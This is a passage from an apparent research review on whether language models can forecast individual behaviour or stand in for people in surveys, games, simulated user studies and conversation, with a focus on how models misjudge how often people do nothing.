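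The strongest reason for doubt is that the models' accuracy depends on news, and there are no articles about whether Ann will answer an e-mail. Without articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did barely better than an even split on Ye and colleagues' questions, and the Claude models in Li and colleagues' study reduced error by only 11% to 15% relative to the base rate. A person's own past behaviour could take the place of news, but the model would have to beat simple summaries of that record, such as how often the person has replied before. Tests on public events don't include that comparison.

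The agents' worst errors are also a bad sign for forecasting individuals. Liptay and colleagues' experts found that in these cases the agent misjudged what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they had said. Anyone forecasting an individual's behaviour faces the same problem, usually with less evidence about motives. But these were 24 cases out of 1,417 questions, and a person's routine actions may depend much less on strategy than a union's actions do.

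Public questions also rarely test very low probabilities. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop questions to which a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Very low probabilities are normal in forecasts about individuals. In the invented example of a company whose subscribers cancel at a rate of 2% a month, nearly every correct forecast is below the range in which these contests have compared people and machines.

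Many practical questions about individuals are conditional, too. For example, an organisation may want to know whether Ann will reply if it sends her a reminder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. In the reminder example, the organisation needs to know what difference the reminder makes. Even a good conditional forecast may not show this, because the people who get reminders may be the ones who were least likely to reply, and nobody observes the same person both with and without a reminder.

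ForecastBench doesn't test everything such an organisation would need. Its yes/no questions don't cover which day a reply is likely to come. It also doesn't test whether forecasters can choose a useful question, which for an individual includes deciding what counts as a reply and how long to wait for one.

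## Language models standing in for people

Researchers studying how individuals behave can ask a language model for a forecast, such as whether an unemployed worker will have a job next month, and compare it with what happened. They can also have a model play a person in a game, a conversation or a simulated website. Both methods give wrong results if the model misjudges how often people do nothing. Models have predicted too little change in forecasts about jobs, but in games and simulations they have often acted far more than people do.

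A prompt that tells a language model to be a particular person can still produce a forecast. In Huang and colleagues' household survey tests, one prompt tells the model that it is the head of an American household, aged 32 and married, and lists what the family has spent. This counts as a forecast because the model answers once and the researchers compare its answer with what that household reported.

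### Forecasting a household's next answer

Huang and colleagues built HouseholdBench, a benchmark of 32 tasks from six American surveys. They tested 13 language models against the no-change forecast and against *gradient-boosted trees*, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They trained the trees separately for each task, on the same facts that the language models received as text.

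On amounts such as spending and earnings, the trees had a 19% lower error than the no-change forecast. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had a 12% lower error without any training on the tasks. The models did about as well on survey answers released after their training data ended, so they were probably not recalling the answers.

The models did worse on some yes-or-no questions about people's status. One task asks whether an unemployed worker will be unemployed, employed or out of the labour force a month later. Half of the workers were still unemployed, but the three leading models that Huang and colleagues examined predicted unemployment for 94% to 100% of all the workers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer in every case on five of the nine tasks with categorical answers.

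A model with perfect probabilities could have made the same predictions, because the task asked for one answer and no probabilities. Suppose each worker has a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 25% chance of finding a job and a 25% chance of giving up the search. The best single guess for every worker is then "still unemployed", just as the best guess for every recipient of the mailing is "no reply". The predictions therefore don't prove that the models put the chance of finding work near zero.

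But best guesses about individuals don't add up to a realistic population. If an economist simulated 1,000 such workers from these answers, between 940 and 1,000 would still be unemployed after a month, instead of 500. For a simulation, it would be better to draw each worker's outcome at random from the probabilities. This would give roughly the right totals, but it would be right for only 37.5% of workers (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for the best guess.

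#### Too little change in jobs, too much in beliefs

The models made the opposite mistake on stated beliefs, such as a person's own estimate of their chance of moving house. No model beat a forecast that repeats the person's previous answer, even though only 26.9% of answers in four of these tasks were exact repeats.

A model can have a larger error than the no-change forecast even when most people change their answers. Suppose that 27 of 100 people repeat their last answer and the other 73 change it by an average of 10 percentage points. The no-change forecast has a total error of 730 points. A model that is off by an average of 3 points for the people who repeat and 9 points for those who change has a total error of 738. The model is more accurate for the people who change, but its total error is larger because the no-change forecast has no error for the 27 who repeat.

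If people are also as likely to raise their answers as to lower them, their last answer is the median of what they will say next, so it is hard to beat on average error. To do better, a forecaster has to predict which way a person's answer will move. The trees also failed to do this, so the difficulty isn't specific to language models.

The two results are compatible because they involve different types of answer. For a job, a model can forecast "no change" by choosing one of three categories, which was often its best guess. For a belief, it has to repeat the previous number exactly, and any small adjustment lowers its score.

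Models also overestimate how strongly people respond to some changes. One survey asked people what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or give away. The median household said 5%, while the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

### A game in which it helps to do nothing

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in a game where each player decides whether to act again. Every player privately picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. The players can't communicate, and the game ends after 15 rounds.

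Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 more than the target. If each of them subtracts 30, the total falls by 90, to 60 below the target. The group wins if one player subtracts 30 and the other two keep their numbers. A player who keeps the same number makes the total easier for the others to correct.

People were more likely to keep one number throughout a game in larger groups. In games that gave the size of the error, 4% of people did so in groups of two or three, 12% in groups of four to seven, and 19% in groups of ten or more. No model did so in any game, and the models changed their numbers far more often than people did, even when the group was close to the target.

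The models also corrected too much. When the total was 10 too high, groups of people lowered it by about 8 on average, and groups of models lowered it by about 14. When the size of the error was available, small groups of people won in 4.3 rounds on average, while the models took between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and the prompt.

Changing often did not always slow the models down. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", small groups of models needed fewer rounds than people did. But models that win faster for a different reason still fail as substitutes for people in an experiment. The human results came from an experiment published in 2011, and the models, which included DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, have all since been replaced by stronger ones. The study can't show whether the newer models also change often.

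### Simulated users who talk too much

More recent models have shown a similar problem in conversation. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated kitchens, homes and phone menus to test AI assistants that watch a user's progress and offer advice. A language model that can also process images plays the user. To check how realistic this simulated user was, they had 45 people play the cooking game with AI assistants.

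| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Messages per 100 time steps, as first reported | 0.39 | 16.10 |
| Messages per 100 time steps, counting all the time that passed | 0.39 | 11.70 |
| Replies within ten steps, as a share of the assistant's messages | 2% | 79% |

The second row compares rates that Zheng and colleagues measured differently. For people, they divided the number of messages by the total elapsed time, but for simulated users they left out the stretches when their program took control of the user to stage a mistake or another planned event. When they counted all the time for both, the gap fell from about 41 times to 30 times.

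Zheng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user talks so much because the program keeps asking it whether to speak. This is plausible. A person who sends 0.39 messages per 100 steps is silent in 99.6% of them, so a model that was asked at every step and wrongly chose to speak in 5% of them would send about 13 times as many messages as the person.

The setting may also have made people unusually quiet. They used the keyboard both to steer the cook and to type messages, so talking probably slowed them down in the game. The simulated user lines up actions in advance and can talk while the cook carries them out. People might have said more if they could speak aloud, but typing seems very unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap.

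The choice of model matters too. When Zheng and colleagues had four models play the user, the simulated user's word count ranged from 147 with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 424 with Qwen3.8-27B.

Instructions about a user's personality had a more realistic effect. People who wanted step-by-step help asked for guidance in 48% of their messages, compared with 21% for people who wanted to be interrupted only when necessary. For simulated users with matching instructions, the figures were 44% and 18%.

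But these comparisons measure differences between groups, so they can look good when the overall level is wrong. Zheng and colleagues also calculated an index of how often users ignored the assistant. It was 0.44 for people who wanted constant help and 0.55 for people who wanted few interruptions. For simulated users, it was 0.13 and 0.28. The two increases received a similarity score of 0.82 out of 1, although simulated users who wanted few interruptions still ignored the assistant less than people who wanted constant help.

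Simulated users could make an assistant look better than it is because they say what they are about to do more often than people. About 24% of their messages did this, compared with 1% of people's messages, so the assistant had far more warning of mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also found that their score for the quality of an assistant's help agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons. This supports the score, but they calculated the score from sessions with real people, so the agreement doesn't show that simulated users are good substitutes.

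### Whether to speak next

In a group conversation, most people are silent most of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten recorded meetings from the AMI corpus in which four people played members of a design team. Someone else spoke next after 64% of utterances. If the three listeners were equally likely to do so, each stayed silent after about 79% of utterances.

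Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, tested whether models can judge when to speak in a conversation. At every pause, a model reads the conversation so far and decides whether to speak. The researchers built a benchmark of more than 120,000 examples from transcripts of the AMI meetings, the television comedy *Friends* and company earnings calls. They labelled each point where the speaker could change as a moment to speak or to stay silent.

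Eight recent models consistently failed when they had only instructions. Fine-tuning them on examples that included written reasoning raised their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on speaking moments and their accuracy on silent moments, by up to 23 percentage points. A model that never speaks scores 50% on this measure, however common silence is, so the gain can't come from simply learning that silence is the usual answer.

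Labels taken from a transcript don't distinguish someone who had nothing to say from someone who was about to speak when a colleague started first. Usually only one person speaks at a time, so both are recorded as silent. A model that speaks at such a moment is wrong according to the label, but speaking may have been a reasonable choice.

#### Learning silence from invented conversations

In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write 16,000 conversations between two to six people and an AI assistant, which gave about 217,000 decisions about whether the assistant should speak. It speaks in about 14% of them, so always predicting silence would be correct about 86% of the time. Only 14% of its contributions follow a direct request, so the model usually has to infer from the discussion that it should speak.

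After fine-tuning on these examples, models missed half of the moments when they should have spoken. Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, and set different penalties for missed moments and needless interruptions. The share of missed moments fell to about 20%. A model can miss fewer moments just by speaking more often, so the drop shows better timing only if needless interruptions didn't rise too much.

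This dataset's designers also chose its rate of silence. They instructed the model to write at least 20 exchanges per conversation and to have the assistant speak one to three times. A model trained on these conversations can learn to follow that rule, but the rule isn't based on a record of how often people want an assistant to speak.

#### People can't predict it well either

Fukuda and colleagues also measured how well people predict who will speak next. Twelve people watched recordings of two meetings, which paused after every utterance so that they could name the person or people they thought would speak.

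People correctly predicted whether the speaker would change 75.0% of the time, while always predicting a change would have been right 64.6% of the time. When the speaker did change, people's F1 score for naming the next speaker was 60%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Qwen3-14B, which read only the transcript, was better than people at naming the next speaker but significantly worse at predicting whether the speaker would change.

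A high score for naming the next speaker is not evidence that a model can predict silence, because the test leaves out every case in which the same person kept talking. Tests of e-mail reply times that include only answered messages have the same gap.

The comparison also put people at some disadvantage. They used English at work but were not native speakers, and they had to remember the discussion while the models could reread it. Without the earlier discussion, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for predicting the next speaker fell from 58% to 26%, about the same as guessing.

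If attentive people often can't tell who will speak next, we can't expect a simulated participant to speak at exactly the moments the real one did. A fairer test is whether it speaks about as often as the real one, and after similar kinds of remarks. A simulated user who talks 30 times as much as a person would still fail that test.

### When the silence is an input

Many simulations avoid the problem by deciding in advance how often each simulated person acts. Their inaction then comes from the program's settings, so it can't count as a prediction.

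Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated 558 users of a site like Weibo, a Chinese social network. At each time step, the program has a 1% chance of activating each user. An activated user sees some posts, and a language model chooses whether the user only reads them or likes, reposts or quotes one.

With that 1% chance of activation per step, a user waits 100 steps on average between activations and has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying inactive for a given 100 steps. These odds are the same for every user at every hour, so the pattern lacks the bursts and daily cycles of real activity, and the language model has no effect on it.

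The choice of people to simulate also affects how much silence there is. Peng and colleagues based the users on real accounts that had posted, reposted or quoted something on the chosen topic. This is a sensible way to find interested people, but it leaves out everyone who read about the topic and said nothing.

There is a good reason to fix the rate at 1%, however. Peng and colleagues wanted to know how people's responses depend on the number of posts they see, so they showed activated users 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts. If the users had also chosen when to visit the site, a difference in responses could have come from either the number of posts or the choice of when to visit.

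The simulation also leaves one kind of inaction to the model, since an activated user can read without responding. Responses changed systematically with the number of posts. The study can therefore provide evidence about whether people respond once they are looking at a page, but not about when they visit. A forecast of daily traffic based on it would largely repeat the 1%.

Game-playing programs have similar settings. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems for playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly working against them and silence can look suspicious. In the simpler system, a player speaks with a probability of 30% whenever nobody in particular is expected to answer. If four players follow that rule, all of them stay silent 24% of the time. Tanaka and colleagues had to add another rule to stop the conversation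 from stalling.

Their main system has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the player wants to express each thought, and usually lets the player speak if the rating is at least 4. Whether the player stays silent therefore depends partly on the conversation. But the researchers chose the threshold by trying different values, so they still partly decided how much the player talks overall.

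### Can prompts or training close the gap?

Prompts have had mixed results. Maini and colleagues told models to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behavior, but this had no systematic effect, and most models took longer to win. *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models too often predict one particular next speaker when several people could plausibly speak, and that explaining the rules of turn-taking in the prompt reduced this bias. Zheng and colleagues' instructions about personality changed how simulated users behaved relative to one another, but they remained far too talkative.

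Training has larger effects. Maini and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason, and gave it nothing for changing. The chance that it kept its number from one round to the next rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups did best with versions of the model whose chance of keeping their number was between these extremes. The result shows that training can change how often a model keeps its number, but not that the reward led to human behaviour, because keeping the number every time is no more human than changing it every time.

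Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on real behaviour, using about 100,000 household survey answers from the 18 tasks that involve no policy change or economic shock. Before fine-tuning, the model's error in predicting amounts in those tasks was 14% higher than that of the no-change forecast. After fine-tuning, and with 16 answers averaged for each prediction, its error was 13% lower than that of the no-change forecast, slightly better than Claude Fable 5.1's.

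The gain did not carry over fully to situations missing from the training data. In tasks about events such as tax rebates and job losses, the same procedure reduced the small model's error on amounts from 43% to 13% above that of the no-change forecast, which assumes the event has no effect. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, got slightly worse on these tasks, with its error rising from 1% to 3% above the no-change forecast's when both versions averaged 16 answers.

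Fine-tuning also did not solve the problem with stated beliefs. It cut the small model's average distance from people's stated probabilities from 0.23 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging 16 answers reduced it to 0.15, which is only as close as the best language models get.
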